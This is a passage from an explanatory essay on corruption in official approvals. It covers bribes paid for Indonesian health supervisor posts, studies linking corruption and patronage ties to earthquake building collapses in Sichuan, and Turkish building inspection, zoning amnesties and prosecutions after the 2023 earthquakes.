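| Government's official rules | 86.1% to 90.5% |
| Health knowledge test | 82.3% to 84.2% |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about who would have applied. The actual hires were clearly better than those the test would have chosen, but the official rules might have produced hires just as good as the bribes did. The official procedure also included an interview, which Weaver left out. When he assumed that interviewers could judge candidates as accurately as his index, the official rules at best produced hires as good as the actual ones.

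Hiring by bribe looks good partly because the alternatives were weak. A test of health knowledge ranks people on only one trait, and a good health worker may not make a good supervisor. The people hired fell short of the best available candidates by roughly half a standard deviation.

That is a large loss by Weaver's rough calculation. He used the link between hospital births and newborn survival to estimate that a supervisor 0.1 standard deviations better was worth about 60 months of salary a year to society. If so, who got the post mattered far more than the money paid for it.

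### When a price picks good candidates

The buyers were good because the better candidates tended to be richer and to want the job more. The richest applicants offered about six months' salary more than the poorest. Among applicants of similar wealth, those near the top of the quality index offered about five months' salary more than those near the bottom.

Suppose four women apply for one post, and each offers as much as she can afford. The numbers are invented.

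| Applicant | Quality score | Offer if the better applicants are richer | Offer if the better applicants are poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 months | 8 months |
| B | 70 | 16 months | 12 months |
| C | 50 | 12 months | 16 months |
| D | 30 | 8 months | 20 months |

A, the best candidate, gets the post in the first situation, and D, the worst, gets it in the second. A lottery would produce an average score of 60. The official collects 20 months of salary either way, so he has no financial reason to prefer one situation to the other. A preference for education could help a little. If C had three more years of schooling than D, she would win the second auction despite offering four months less, but A would need eight more years than D to win.

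Weaver describes the same condition in a model with equal numbers of good and bad candidates. A share p of the good ones and 1 − p of the bad ones badly want the job. Wealth ranges evenly from 0 to 1 among bad candidates and from w to 1 + w among good ones, so w is negative if the good candidates are poorer. There are S posts for each unit of good candidates, and they go to the keen candidates whose wealth exceeds 1 − S + pw. It follows that good candidates get this share of the posts:

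p + p(1 − p)w/S

With p at 0.6 and one post for every ten candidates (S = 0.2), good candidates win 84% of the posts if they are richer (w = 0.2) and 36% if they are poorer (w = −0.2). The ratio of approval rates, p1/p2, is about 5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, which is worse than a lottery. With one post for every four candidates, good candidates win 70% of the posts if they are richer and 50% if they are poorer. Scarcity therefore makes a price screen better where good candidates are richer and worse where they are poorer.

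### What happened to services

Wealth and quality were positively correlated in most of the groups Weaver studied. He calculated this correlation within each group and compared it with the later change in services. The table shows the estimated difference between a group with a correlation of 0.5 and one with a correlation of −0.5, obtained by multiplying his monthly estimates by 20.

| Service | Average at the start | Difference after 20 months |
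|---|---|---|
| Hospital births per health worker each month | 2.6 | 0.46 |
| Newborns who got a checkup | 78% | 24 points |
| Pregnant women who got nutrition advice | 11% | 16 points |
| Health workers treating a tuberculosis patient | 20% | 2 points |

Services improved more where the richer women were also the better candidates, as the model predicts, but the estimates are imprecise. Those for births and newborn checkups are borderline statistically significant, the one for nutrition advice is weaker, and the one for tuberculosis could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on births is also about three times the gain from having a supervisor who scores one standard deviation higher on the index, so the true effect is probably smaller.

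Nobody assigned the correlations at random, so the groups might have differed in other ways. Weaver compared them on 18 characteristics, including earlier trends in births, and found no overall pattern of differences. This makes other explanations less likely, though it cannot rule out differences he did not measure.

### Why a license is different

When an official has one post to sell, applicants compete for it and their offers determine their ranking. A licensing office can serve everyone who pays, so it does not need to rank them. If the four women in the example were applying for licenses at a going rate of eight months' salary, all four would get one in both situations, and no one could judge their quality from the approval. Delhi's licensing agents worked much like this, quoting nearly the same price to men who could not drive as to men who could.

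The better health workers valued the supervisor post more, whereas in Delhi the men who could not drive had the most reason to pay for a license.

Even when posts are scarce, the winner may still be incompetent, because an auction selects the highest bidder and sets no minimum standard. In Weaver's case, every bidder already worked in the health service. Selling a surgeon's post to anyone with enough money would be far more dangerous, even if richer bidders were slightly better on average.

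Selling a scarce good can also fail to get it to the people who should come first if they are poor. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of hospital beds, which a patient may need badly but be unable to pay for. Loans from a government bank can have the same problem, because the borrowers who would put the money to best use may have the least to offer an official. Strict rules about who gets a bed will tempt greedy officials to take bribes, but honest ones will follow the rules, and more beds may go to the sick. A system with more bribery can therefore allocate beds better than one that lets officials sell them freely.

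### What the comparison leaves out

Weaver's index covers only what he could measure, and it explains about 16% of the variation in how much health workers' services improved. When Weaver added ratings by superiors, ratings by the health workers, and the health workers' reports of how active their supervisors were, the figure rose only to about 19%, so these additions give no sign that the index missed a large part of quality. But all of these tests are based on the amount of service the supervisors' workers delivered, so a supervisor who demanded money from patients or subordinates could still score well.

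Selling posts seems likely to attract dishonest people, but an exam may not keep them out. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that Indian students who cheated on a simple task were more likely to want government jobs, and that selecting applicants for ability would not change the average tendency toward corruption among those hired. In Weaver's study, more than half of the women who would have won posts under the merit-based systems admitted offering a bribe. His team also asked health workers to roll a die 40 times and report the results, and paid them for each five or six they reported. About 58% reported so many winning rolls that an honest player would match their total in no more than 5% of games.

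The size of the bribes raises another concern. *Corruption Type*, a guide from Transparency International's health program, warns that health workers who buy their posts may try to recover the money by demanding bribes. Weaver's service data would not show the cost to patients. But a buyer can sometimes recover the money from an honest salary if the government pays more than other employers. *Estimating government worker skills* (Frick and Gathen, 2026) estimates that Indonesia's government pays 43% more than comparable private jobs for the same skills. With that premium, a bribe of 17 months' salary would take a little under five years to earn back, ignoring interest. A buyer might still demand bribes, even if she could come out ahead without stealing.

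The sale may also have discouraged good candidates from applying. Weaver estimated who would have applied in an honest system by asking the health workers whether they would have applied if money and connections played no part and they had an equal chance against a given number of rivals. One woman would have applied with a one in three chance but not with a one in four chance. Her test score gave her an estimated 71% chance of winning in her group, so he counted her as an applicant. Doing this for everyone barely changed the results, because most of the strongest candidates either would have applied at low odds or did not want the job at all.

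This evidence covers only women who were already health workers. Others may have chosen a different career because they could not afford a promotion. Those who stayed may have worked less hard because good work would not get them promoted. Working with Sierra Leone's health ministry, Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta (2022) found in *Promotions and Productivity* that linking promotion to performance made the lowest tier of health workers more productive. Selling the posts gives up that benefit, and a comparison of the winners' quality does not measure the loss.

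### Evidence from other countries

Later research offers some support for Weaver's account but does not repeat his comparison. Frick and Gathen found that Indonesian government workers from 1988 to 2014 were more skilled than average, which they describe as consistent with Weaver's work. Their skill estimates do not show which workers had paid for their jobs. Frick and Gathen also found that average skill fell in years when the government hired more people, as one would expect when it has to accept less skilled candidates.

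Uganda's anticorruption agency, the Inspectorate of Government, surveyed 748 people who had applied for local government jobs in 20 districts. *An Assessment of the Cost and Extent of Corruption in Recruitment* (2024), its report, concludes that bribes were among the main factors in who got hired, while political connections and favoritism played a minor role. Recruiters asked for about 3 million shillings for a junior post such as nursing assistant, and 40 to 50 million for a department head post. Health applicants paid about 92% of the total recruiters asked of them, compared with 37% across all sectors.

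These sales may have screened less well than the auctions Weaver describes. Applicants were most likely to pay at shortlisting. If several candidates pay the same asking price to get on the list, the payment, like a license fee, does not rank them. The Inspectorate of Government also found forged academic documents, which would undermine even the minimum requirements. It blames corruption for putting unqualified people in public jobs, but its survey measured payments, not how well the people who paid could do the work.

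Hiring by favor differs from selling jobs because candidates don't have to outbid each other. The Inspectorate cites research from Brazil which found that political patronage led to the hiring of less qualified public workers. The officials Weaver studied also gave some weight to connections, but a rival could offset a connection by offering about five more months of salary.

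## Corruption and earthquake deaths, from country averages to single buildings in Sichuan

Weaver could see within 20 months how well the new health supervisors were doing, but a badly built school can stand for decades before anyone learns that it should have failed inspection. Each stage of construction covers up the one before, so nobody can see how much steel is inside a column once the concrete has set. Ambraseys and Bilham (2011), in *Corruption kills*, call construction "a process of concealment", which makes it easy to leave out expensive parts that matter only in an earthquake.

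The engineer Ambraseys and the geologist Bilham calculated that about 83% of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 occurred in countries more corrupt than expected for their income. That figure is weak evidence about inspections. Better evidence comes from Sichuan, China, where an economist compared individual buildings after the 2008 earthquake.

### How the 83% was calculated

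Poor countries tend to be more corrupt, and poor people tend to live in weaker houses, so a link between corruption and earthquake deaths could reflect poverty alone. Ambraseys and Bilham tried to remove the effect of income from their measure of corruption. They started with the index that the campaign group Transparency International has published since 1995, which combined 13 polls about how corrupt people thought each country was, on a scale from 0 (highly corrupt) to 10. They then found the line that best predicted a country's score from its national income per person, averaged over 1960 to 2009.

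They call a country's distance from that line its "expectation index", which ranged from −2 to +3. If countries at a certain income usually score 4, one that scores 3 gets −1, meaning it is more corrupt than expected, and one that scores 5 gets +1.

They also compiled a new catalogue of earthquake deaths from government reports and other sources, and separated deaths in collapsing dwellings from deaths in tsunamis, landslides and fires. Collapsing dwellings killed an average of 18,300 people a year after 1980. Countries with a negative index had 82.6% of the deaths from building collapse.

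### What the figure leaves open

The 83% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the people at risk live in those countries, which the article doesn't give. The figure would be striking if half of them lived there, but would mean almost nothing if four-fifths did. The share of bad drivers among license holders is similarly hard to interpret when nobody knows how many applicants could drive.

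The adjustment for income is also incomplete, because it removes the effect of income from the corruption score but not from the death toll. Haiti, one of the article's extreme examples, is very poor as well as very corrupt, and its people would have lived in weaker houses than New Zealanders even if its inspectors had been honest. Ambraseys and Bilham acknowledge that their correlation cannot fully separate poverty from corruption, but they still think corruption is probably the main reason for many of the deaths in countries that are more corrupt than their incomes would predict.

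Another problem is that the relevant corruption is from the time when a country's buildings went up, but the index did not exist before 1995, as Ambraseys and Bilham point out. They assumed that earlier scores would have been similar, because scores changed only slowly afterward. Even if that holds back to 1980, many of the houses that fell in the 1980s must have been much older. Building age can distort the comparison, as it does for Japan, which is rich and has little corruption but lost many people in the Kobe earthquake. Ambraseys and Bilham attribute those deaths to buildings older than Japan's earthquake code.

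The index also measures perceived corruption, and the Indonesian road study showed how poorly people can judge corruption they cannot see. The deaths might even affect the index, if news reports of shoddy construction after a disaster worsen a country's score.

A few disasters dominate the totals. An average of 18,300 deaths a year implies about 550,000 over 30 years. Estimates of deaths in Haiti's 2010 earthquake range from under 85,000, which Ambraseys and Bilham consider probably accurate, to 300,000, a difference equal to almost 40% of the 30-year total. Ambraseys and Bilham acknowledge that their figures have no predictive value.

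Finally, a country's corruption score cannot show what went wrong with the buildings. Someone may have bribed an inspector, a builder may have cheated an honest one, or there may have been no inspection. After the Nepal earthquake of April 2015, Global Anticorruption Blog's *Death by Corruption* cited the 83% figure as part of the best evidence that corruption causes such deaths. A reader replied that most of the damage was to old mud houses, that rural people built their own homes outside any code, and that nobody had reported deaths from the collapse of Kathmandu's tall buildings. The reader offered little data, but the objection is a good one, because the collapse of a house that never needed approval is not evidence that approvals were false.

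### Comparing earthquakes one by one

Regression studies address some of these problems by estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Anbarci, Escaleras and Register (2005), in *Earthquake fatalities*, found that inequality and low income both raised the number of deaths from a given earthquake. They blame a collective failure to take precautions, such as writing and enforcing building codes. This failure can occur without bribery.

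Two years later the same economists studied 344 major earthquakes from 1975 to 2003 and found that earthquakes killed more people where public officials were more corrupt. They accounted for each earthquake's magnitude and distance from population centers, and for the country's level of development and how often it has earthquakes. They also allowed for the possibility that corruption was partly a result of the other conditions they were studying.

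This analysis is stronger evidence than the 83% because it compares earthquakes of similar strength in countries at similar levels of development. *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (Keefer, Neumayer and Plumper, 2010) similarly found that mortality from 1960 to 2005 was higher under corrupt regimes than under others, whether or not the country was prone to earthquakes.

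Evidence about the building trade itself is rarer. Across 42 countries between 2006 and 2016, disasters left more people homeless where firms reported more corruption in construction. But countries differ in many ways that are hard to measure, and none of these comparisons can link a collapsed building to the officials in charge when it was built.

### Two sets of records in Sichuan

The magnitude 7.9 earthquake that struck Sichuan on May 12, 2008, killed 87,587 people, most of them in collapsing buildings. The government blamed the force of the shaking, but the damage was strangely uneven. In Dujiangyan, the earthquake destroyed Xinjian Primary School but barely damaged a kindergarten and a hotel beside it.

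Cao (2022), in *Institutional Weakness and Societal Vulnerability*, looked for an explanation in local politics. No public register listed the damaged buildings with their construction dates, so Cao took the dates from county gazetteers, which are official local histories, and matched them to descriptions of damage in relief reports that counties compiled after the earthquake. The gazetteers came out before the earthquake, so their editors could not have chosen buildings according to how they fared in it.

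The two sources had 1,065 buildings in common, in 37 counties. All were schools, hospitals, government headquarters, other public buildings such as libraries, or factories, mostly state-owned. They were built between 1978, when China first had strict building codes, and 2007. Cao rated the damage from 1 (intact or slightly damaged) to 5 (fully collapsed), with 4 for a partial collapse. Where a report described the damage only in words, a second person scored it without knowing which county the building was in.

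For each building, Cao identified the county's two top officials, the Communist Party secretary and the governor, in the year construction began. Counties answer to prefectures, whose leaders nominated county officials during this period. Cao counted a county as having a patronage tie that year if either official shared a home city with one of the prefecture's two top leaders. In China, a shared hometown is a common basis for trading favors. But it can also help a superior keep watch on a subordinate, so ties would not necessarily make buildings worse. About 16% of the buildings, or roughly 170, were started in years with a tie.

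### Same county, different year

Cao used difference-in-differences because counties with more ties may have been closer to the epicenter. Comparing all buildings from years with a tie to all other buildings would therefore be misleading. The invented damage scores below illustrate the method.

| | Built in 1990 | Built in 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A, with a tie only in 1996 | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.1 |
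| County B, with no tie in either year | 2.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 |

Buildings from both years had more damage in County A, perhaps because the shaking was stronger there. In County B the newer buildings had less damage than the older ones, perhaps because construction methods had improved. If County A had followed the same trend, its 1996 buildings would have scored 2.8. They scored 3.1, so the estimated effect of the tie is 0.3.

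Cao did this for all the counties and years at once with the equation

damage = β × tie + county effect + year effect + other controls + error

where tie is 1 if the county had a patronage tie when construction began and 0 if it did not. The county effect absorbs whatever was constant about a place, and the year effect whatever was common to buildings of the same age. The number of interest is β, the extra damage associated with a tie. The method does not require chance to decide which counties had ties. It does require that, without them, damage in the different counties would have followed the same pattern over time.

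With the full set of controls, β was 0.30. The estimated probability of partial or full collapse was 15.7% for a building from a year without a tie and 28.7% for one from a year with a tie, an increase of 13 percentage points, or 83%. The match with Ambraseys and Bilham's 83% is a coincidence. Across the 170 or so buildings from years with a tie, the increase amounts to about 22 extra collapses.

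These are not rates of false approval, because whether a building fell also depended on how hard the ground shook.

### Could something else explain the difference?

Some other factor might explain why a county had a tie and bad buildings in the same year, so Cao repeated the estimate in several ways. The table gives the results on the five-point damage scale, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors. Every row after the second includes the full set of controls.

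| Comparison | Extra damage with a tie | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All buildings, no controls | 0.44 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| Allowing for county and year | 0.31 | 0.09 to 0.53 |
| Full controls, including local shaking and building type | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.49 |
| Also allowing for county income and population | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.42 |
| Buildings in the same grid square, about 1.6 km across | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.46 |
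| Officials from the same home city | 0.16 | −0.02 to 0.33 |
| Counties in the same prefecture and year | 0.58 | 0.21 to 0.96 |
| Tie to a leader of a neighboring prefecture instead | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.27 |

Poverty explains some of the effect, since the estimate fell by over a quarter when Cao allowed for county income and population. The sixth row casts the most doubt on the finding. There, the model allows for the possibility that officials from certain cities oversaw worse construction whoever their superiors were. The estimate falls by about half and its interval includes zero, although an effect still appears in a version of the model designed for ranked categories of damage. The direction is the same throughout, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the 83% suggests.

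The last row tests whether well-connected officials were simply a different kind of person. It covers years when an official's fellow townsman ran the neighboring prefecture, so the official had a powerful friend but not a boss who could protect him. Buildings from those years had about the same damage as others.

The timing also fits. Buildings from the three years before a county gained a tie were no weaker than usual, and they should have been weaker if these counties were already in decline. Damage rose among buildings begun after that and fell again once the tie ended, though the estimates for the later drop are noisier.

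The sample is more of a concern, because a county might have reported only its most dramatic damage. Cao had construction dates for 6,128 buildings in the gazetteers but found damage data for only about 17% of them. Buildings with a tie in the year of construction were not noticeably more or less likely to have damage data. Former officials who had influence over the relief reports would probably have wanted to leave out collapses of buildings from their own time in office, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

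Differences in design are harder to rule out, because tall and low buildings behave differently in an earthquake and Cao knew the number of stories for only 55 of the 1,065 buildings and the floor area for 611. In the larger set of gazetteer buildings, officials with ties did not choose more dangerous sites or put up buildings of noticeably different sizes. They also did not build more, so there is no sign that they traded quality for quantity.

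The sample includes almost no residential or commercial buildings, so Cao checked whether the pattern extended further by comparing total losses in all 181 counties of Sichuan. Each additional year with a tie since 1978 was associated with about 8% more deaths and 3% more economic loss. Cao does not claim that ties caused these losses, because they may have been more common in counties that were badly run anyway. The appendix text gives about 46% more deaths for counties that had ever had a tie, but the appendix table shows a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

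An early version of the study, Cao's *The Social Costs of Patronage Ties* (2020), used the same 1,065 buildings. Cao's own summary, *Connections and Buildings collapse in the Sichuan Earthquake* (2023), still cites the study as a working paper. No journal version or published reply seems to have appeared, so probably no one else has checked how the two sets of records were matched.

### Signs that officials did not enforce the code

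Cao attributes the extra damage to weak enforcement. The most direct evidence for this comes from comparing the shaking at each site with the shaking that the building code required buildings there to survive.

Buildings from years without a tie collapsed about as often where the shaking matched the required resistance as where it was weaker. Their collapses became much more common only where the shaking exceeded the requirement, as one would expect of buildings that met the code. Buildings from years with a tie already collapsed in large numbers where the shaking matched the requirement. In the strongest shaking, Cao found no statistical difference between the two groups.

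This rules out the possibility that buildings from years with a tie were adequate and the others were exceptionally strong, because the gap should then have been widest in the strongest shaking. A building that falls in shaking it was supposed to survive is fairly good evidence of a false approval, but not conclusive. Cao took the shaking intensity from a US Geological Survey map, which may be wrong for a particular street, and an owner may have altered the building after inspection.

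The estimated effect also depended on which official had the tie. A county's party secretary sets policy, while its governor runs the administration that enforces the rules. With full controls, a governor's tie added 0.33 points of damage and a party secretary's only 0.07. Cao infers that the problem was enforcement, since a decision to put growth ahead of safety would more likely have come from the party secretary. But both estimates are imprecise, and a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that the gap between them could be due to chance.

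Private donors and investors seem to have made up for the missing enforcement on some projects. They often put their names on the building and helped supervise the work. A tie added 0.35 points of damage to buildings without private money, but its estimated effect on privately funded buildings was about −0.05, or practically nothing. Larger budgets probably don't explain this, because privately funded buildings did no better than others in years without a tie. However, the difference in the tie's effect is only borderline significant with full controls, and the gazetteers mentioned funding only occasionally.

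### Where officials bore the risk themselves

The extra damage was concentrated in hospitals and schools. For government headquarters and factories, the estimated effect of a tie was slightly negative, with a wide margin of error. Cao points out that county officials work in the headquarters, and many live there. Officials with ties appear to have been able to get a building up to standard when they would be inside it. If they had not understood earthquake engineering, or had underestimated the danger, their own offices should have had extra damage too.

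Driving examiners in Delhi and factory auditors in Gujarat could avoid the risks created by what they approved. In Sichuan, the same administration oversaw buildings that put its own leaders at risk and buildings that mainly put other people at risk, so the two can be compared.

Cao found a statistically significant difference between hospitals and the other types of building, but that result does not show that schools differed from headquarters. Headquarters may also have been so solid that a tie could do little to weaken them. Cao cites a separate survey of 484 buildings in which 87% of government headquarters remained safe apart from some repairs, while 57% of schools were unusable or had to be demolished at once, more than twice the share of homes.

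The county totals offer some support. In every sector Cao examined, losses rose with the number of years a county had had a tie. Government agencies were the only sector where the increase could easily have been due to chance.

### Ties, not bribes

Cao's data cover where officials came from and what happened to the buildings, but not the contractors or their dealings with officials. They therefore cannot show whether anyone paid for an approval, and Cao describes shirking or corruption as only a plausible explanation. The county leaders headed the governments responsible for enforcement, but they did not necessarily sign off on the buildings themselves, and the records do not include the inspectors below them.

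Some county officials had no tie when they took office but gained one when the prefecture's leadership changed. Buildings from the years after that change were significantly more damaged. The tie had not helped these officials get their jobs, so a likely reason is that they expected protection and became less careful. Other officials had a tie when they were appointed but lost it when their superior left. Buildings that went up under them after that were also worse than those built under officials who had never had a tie, though this result is weaker. It suggests that prefecture leaders also appointed less able or less honest people from their own hometowns.

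Cao then checked which of 261 county officials were later investigated for corruption. Among officials with no collapsed building from their time in office, those with ties were slightly less likely than others to be investigated. Among officials with at least one collapse, those with ties were much more likely to be investigated. For officials without ties, a collapse made no apparent difference to the chance of an investigation.

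Cao suggests that officials with ties were generally more corrupt, and that their superiors shielded them until the earthquake exposed the results. That would explain the pattern, but it could also have arisen because investigators looked harder at well-connected officials after a school collapsed. The data show only that an investigation took place, not whether it concerned a building or ended in a conviction.

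## Building approvals before the collapses in Turkey and Bangkok

Cao's records linked damaged buildings to officials' hometown ties, but could not show whether anyone had paid for an approval. Criminal investigators can look for payments by questioning the people who signed a permit and seizing the file. Prosecutors opened criminal cases after the earthquakes of February 6, 2023, which killed more than 53,000 people in southeastern Turkey, and after an earthquake brought down an unfinished tower in Bangkok on March 28, 2025. Turkish courts have since convicted officials of negligence, but no court in either country is known to have found that a bribe bought the approval of a building that fell.

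Public discussion of these disasters often uses "corruption" for four different things.

| How an unsafe building gets its papers | What happens | What a court must find |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | An official or inspector consents in return for a payment or favor | The exchange |
| Forgery | Someone presents a false signature, drawing or test result | That the document is false, and who made or used it |
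| Negligence | The approver consents without taking proper care | The duty, the failure and its link to the deaths |
| Legal amnesty | The state registers illegal building work for a fee | No offense, because the law allows it |

### Inspectors chosen by the owner

In 2001, two years after an earthquake near Izmit killed about 17,000 people, Turkey began to require that private firms of architects and engineers inspect new buildings. The requirement applied at first in pilot provinces, including Hatay and Gaziantep, and from 2011 across the country. The New Arab's *Never on the stand* (2024), a year-long investigation of collapsed buildings in those two provinces, reports that contractors could appoint and pay the inspection firms, and that owners and contractors had long regarded inspections as a formality. Formally, the building's owner chose the firm, but the contractor was often a part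 owner, because in a typical Turkish project one party provides the land, another builds, and they divide the apartments.

The inspection firms had much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. Since January 1, 2019, the environment ministry has assigned them through an electronic system. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, each city has a separate list of firms for each of three groups of buildings, in an order drawn by lot before a notary. The system gives the next building to the firm whose contracts so far have the lowest total price. Ending a contract requires grounds that the ministry accepts, so an owner can no longer simply dismiss a strict inspector.

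This system shares out the work by value and is less random than a lottery. If owners can learn the scores, they can predict which firm is next and time their applications to get a lenient one. The assigned firm can still take a bribe, and no independent retests like those in the Gujarat experiment appear in the summary.

The earthquakes came only four years after this change, so most of the buildings they hit had been built under older rules. Even so, inspected buildings seem to have held up fairly well. The New Arab reports that only 98 of the 29,997 privately inspected buildings in Hatay collapsed, or about one in 300. The authorities counted 5,885 wrecked buildings in the province, the vast majority built before 1999.

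We cannot credit the low collapse rate entirely to inspection, because the inspected buildings were also newer. Measuring the effect of inspection would require comparing them with uninspected buildings of the same age on similar ground. The 98 collapses are also not a count of false approvals. But if owner-chosen inspectors had let most buildings go up dangerously weak, the collapse rate would probably have been higher.

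Civil engineers told The New Arab that about 50 of the 98 buildings stood in Odabaşı, a neighborhood of Antakya on loose river-valley ground. A lawyer there said permits had once allowed three or four floors, but that a few years later contractors got permits for eight to ten. If these buildings collapsed because they were too tall for the ground, the main mistake was the municipality's decision to allow that height, which an inspection firm would normally have accepted.

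The ten-story Ilgım Apartmanı in Odabaşı was only three years old when it collapsed. An expert report found nobody responsible and cited the strength of the shaking as one reason for the collapse. A lawyer who lost four relatives there said that investigators had collected too little material for testing, and that the rubble was gone by the time anyone noticed.

Inspectors can also approve buildings for reasons other than money. Emir Şahin, a technician at an inspection firm in Gaziantep, told The New Arab that threats against inspectors, including death threats, were common. At one site he asked how the building next door got a balcony that was not in its approved plans. The contractor replied that he would add one too, as soon as Şahin finished his inspection.

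### The 2018 zoning amnesty

A zoning amnesty lets owners register illegal building work by paying the state a fee. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counts more than 20 such laws in Turkey since 1946. The 2018 amnesty, which the government extended several times, had raised about 17 billion lira ($3.8 billion) by 2019. The government says more than 3 million households and companies obtained deeds through it.

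*Before fatal collapse, Turkish building had skirted code thanks to Erdogan policy* (Gauthier-Villars and Thomas, 2023) traces the paperwork of one building that used the policy. The Trend Garden Residence in Malatya was built in the late 1990s, with 12 apartments above a commercial ground floor. Around 2018 or 2019, somebody divided the apartments into 42 smaller units. Further work turned the attic into a seventh floor with a cafeteria, and the building opened as serviced apartments in late 2021. It collapsed in the first earthquake, killing 29 people.

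A municipal official found no record of an application to remodel the building. He said the municipality would probably have refused one, because it generally opposes remodeling older buildings. But in December 2019 the urbanization ministry issued 42 amnesty decisions for the address "on the basis of information provided by the applicant".

Owners applied for the amnesty online and paid. The ministry's guidance did not mention any independent assessment, and the law left owners responsible for their buildings' earthquake resistance. Owners of sound and dangerous buildings could therefore get the same approval by the same steps. The ratio of the approval rates for the two groups was presumably close to 1, though no official needed to take a bribe. In Malatya, the amnesty also bypassed a municipal check that might have stopped the work.

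Some people misunderstood what the papers meant. Anil Ozhan, whose family owned a pharmacy on the Trend Garden's ground floor, knew about the amnesty but believed someone had thoroughly assessed the remodeling first. "I'd be mad if I heard it wasn't," he told Reuters.

Specialists said they could not tell whether the remodeling contributed to the collapse, and Reuters had no evidence that it had. One of them, an engineer who saw the original drawings, thought the frame reasonably well designed but noticed a "soft story", a ground floor made weaker than those above it by a higher ceiling and fewer walls. Prosecutors arrested at least three people on preliminary charges of causing death by negligence. The Trend Garden is therefore good evidence that a building can be approved under an amnesty without being examined, but not that the amnesty caused any deaths.

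A better test would compare collapse rates for registered and unregistered buildings of similar age and exposure to shaking. The ministry did not tell Reuters how many collapsed buildings had amnesty papers. In February 2026 an opposition member of parliament, Yıldırım Kara (2026), asked the justice minister the same question. Evidence may already be missing, because a lawyers' association cited by The New Arab says investigators in two badly hit districts took samples only from buildings that had a contractor. That left out the self-built houses most likely to have used an amnesty.

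Amnesties may also weaken approvals for buildings that never receive an amnesty. The Carnegie Endowment argues that they assure contractors that substandard buildings will get licenses when an election comes. A builder who expects an amnesty has less reason to fear a municipality's refusal. After the 1999 earthquake, a parliamentary commission recommended ending amnesties because they encouraged illegal construction.

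### The permits for the İsias Hotel

The İsias Hotel in Adıyaman collapsed on February 6, 2023, killing 72 people, including 24 children from Northern Cyprus who had come for a volleyball tournament. In December 2024 a court convicted the owner, the architect and others of causing death by conscious negligence, and sentenced the owner to just over 18 years in prison. Six municipal officials who had roles in the hotel's permits stood trial separately.

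In January 2026 the court convicted three of them of the same offense. Bianet's *Three former municipal officials sentenced to 10 years over deadly hotel collapse* names them as Osman Bulut, a former deputy mayor; Mehmet Salih Alkayış, a former zoning director who had signed a renovation permit in 2001; and Bilal Balcı, the head of the permit office. The court acquitted the other three, including Yusuf Gül, who had approved the original permit in 1993. Kıbrıs Postası's *Three Public Officials Sentenced To 10 Years In Grand Isias Hotel Case* (2026) reports that the court reduced the sentences from 12 years to 10 for good conduct.

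The victims' families wanted convictions for "possible intent", a more serious offense than conscious negligence. They argued that the officials had known about the building's faults and ignored them. In its judgment, the court said the officials had believed that the harm would not occur or had relied on chance. It could not establish intent because Adıyaman's official earthquake risk rating had changed over the years, the strength of the earthquakes was unprecedented, and many years had passed since the permits were issued.

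None of these findings involves a payment, and news reports of the charges and the judgment do not mention a bribe. The verdict does not rule one out, because a bribed official could also be guilty of negligence.

Bulut's defense reveals more about how the municipality examined buildings. Cyprus Mail's *Verdict expected in trial of public officials over hotel collapse* (2026) reports that he said he had been a history teacher and had "no technical knowledge". He told the court that other people had already prepared and signed the project, and "I only signed the permit". A lawyer for Abdurrahman Karaaslan, one of the acquitted men, described his client as a clerk with no training in construction oversight.

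Senior officials normally rely on technical staff. But if an official signs every file they send him, his signature adds nothing to their screening, and if they haven't examined the building, nobody has. By Bulut's own account, his approval depended entirely on other people's work. A defense lawyer also said that official records showed the hotel was 27 meters high, above the legal limit, and that the authorities had failed to act. Anyone checking the file could have noticed the height without knowing how much steel was in the columns.

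The families said they would appeal, and the court left the three men free with a ban on foreign travel. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *3 public officials acquitted in Turkey hotel collapse case, others avoid jail* also reports that investigators had rejected a complaint against the mayor at the time, and that the court refused to merge the officials' case with the owners'.

### Permission to investigate officials

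Under Law 4483, Turkish prosecutors need permission from an administrative authority before they can investigate an official's conduct in office. Depending on the official's rank, that authority may be a district governor, a provincial governor, a minister or the president. It makes its own preliminary inquiry before deciding whether to grant permission. Officials therefore screen the cases against other officials, some of whom they supervise.

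The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly criticized this rule. In a case about two housing estates where 195 people died in the 1999 earthquake, it found that Turkey had not effectively investigated the officials responsible for supervising and inspecting the buildings. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *HRW urges Turkey to ensure accountability for deaths in 2023 earthquakes* explains that the court also found that the bodies granting permission were not independent of the government and that judges did too little to review their decisions.

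The practice after 2023 looked similar. In February 2024, Human Rights Watch said that prosecutors had brought cases against contractors, building inspectors and technical staff, but none yet against public officials, mayors or council members, according to Bianet's *HRW calls for investigation into public officials for collapsed buildings in earthquake*. To find out how often prosecutors got permission, Human Rights Watch and a Turkish group, Citizens' Assembly, had sent requests to the interior ministry, the governorates of all 11 affected provinces and 46 district governorates (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Most of these bodies did not share the information.

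The ministry said the numbers were confidential. A court rejected that argument, but Human Rights Watch's *Accountability Elusive Two Years after Türkiye's Devastating Earthquakes* (2025) reports that the groups were still asking for the figures in early 2025. By then 1,491 trials were under way and 118 defendants had received prison sentences, all open to appeal. A year later, according to justice ministry figures that Yıldırım Kara cites, prosecutors had charged 2,763 people and courts had sentenced 202 to prison. She asked the minister how many of those sentenced were officials who had signed permits or inspections.

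Separating officials' files from the main case can cause further delay. The New Arab found this in most of the cases it reviewed in which officials were suspected. At the İlke Apartmanı in Antakya, where the indictment lists 49 dead, experts found a local mayor and a zoning official partly at fault. Prosecutors moved the two men's case to a separate file to request permission, and a lawyer who checked the file in March 2024 found it empty.

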